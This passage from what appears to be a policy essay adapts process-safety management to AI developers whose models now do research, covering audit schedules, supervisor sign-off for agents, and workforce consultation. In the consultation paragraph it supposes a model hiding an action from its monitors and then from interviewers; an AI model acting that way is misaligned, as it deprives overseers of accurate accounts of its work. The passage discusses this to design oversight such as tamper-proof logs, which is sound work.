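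Fixed dates are still useful as a backstop, because some problems arise without any event to prompt a review. The team that answers alerts may shrink as people leave, or managers may stop reading its reports. The firm also decides for itself whether a trigger has been met, and a fixed date leaves it less room to argue that no review is due. At the current pace, yearly audits would allow three doublings between audits, which is a lot but far fewer than nine.

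### AI agents as research staff

AI models are also starting to do the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and has an interest in the result.

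PSM assumes that operators are people the firm can train and consult. An AI agent that starts a training experiment overnight does an operator's job, but the developer also has to test it like equipment and contain it like a hazard. If a developer listed its agents only as software, there might be nobody checking who had authorised their work.

The solution in DOE's contracts would transfer well. They make line managers responsible for safety, including anyone who supervises employees. A developer could likewise make one person responsible for each agent's work, and require that person's approval before the agent goes beyond its written task. But if a researcher supervised 20 agents that each proposed three changes a day, checking all 60 at ten minutes each would take ten hours, and the researcher would soon approve them without reading. To avoid this, the developer could give each supervisor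 fewer agents, or let agents make small changes within limits that a person has set.

Consulting the workforce also becomes harder when an AI agent runs an experiment alone, because no employee may have seen what the documents leave out. A developer can ask the agent, but a model that had hidden an action from its monitors might also hide it from an interviewer. Accounts from several copies of one model are not independent, since the copies may all overlook the same thing. Tamper-proof logs would be better evidence, and people should still make up the core of any hazard analysis team.

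A developer could reasonably give agents more authority to stop work than to start it, because an unnecessary pause wastes some money, while restarting a run too early could cause the accident that the pause was meant to prevent. Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses the people and the AI have to work together as a high-reliability organisation. Most of the high-reliability organisations that have been studied had crews whose roles changed slowly. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, a staff participation plan written there in February would have left out whoever was leading about a quarter of the research by August.
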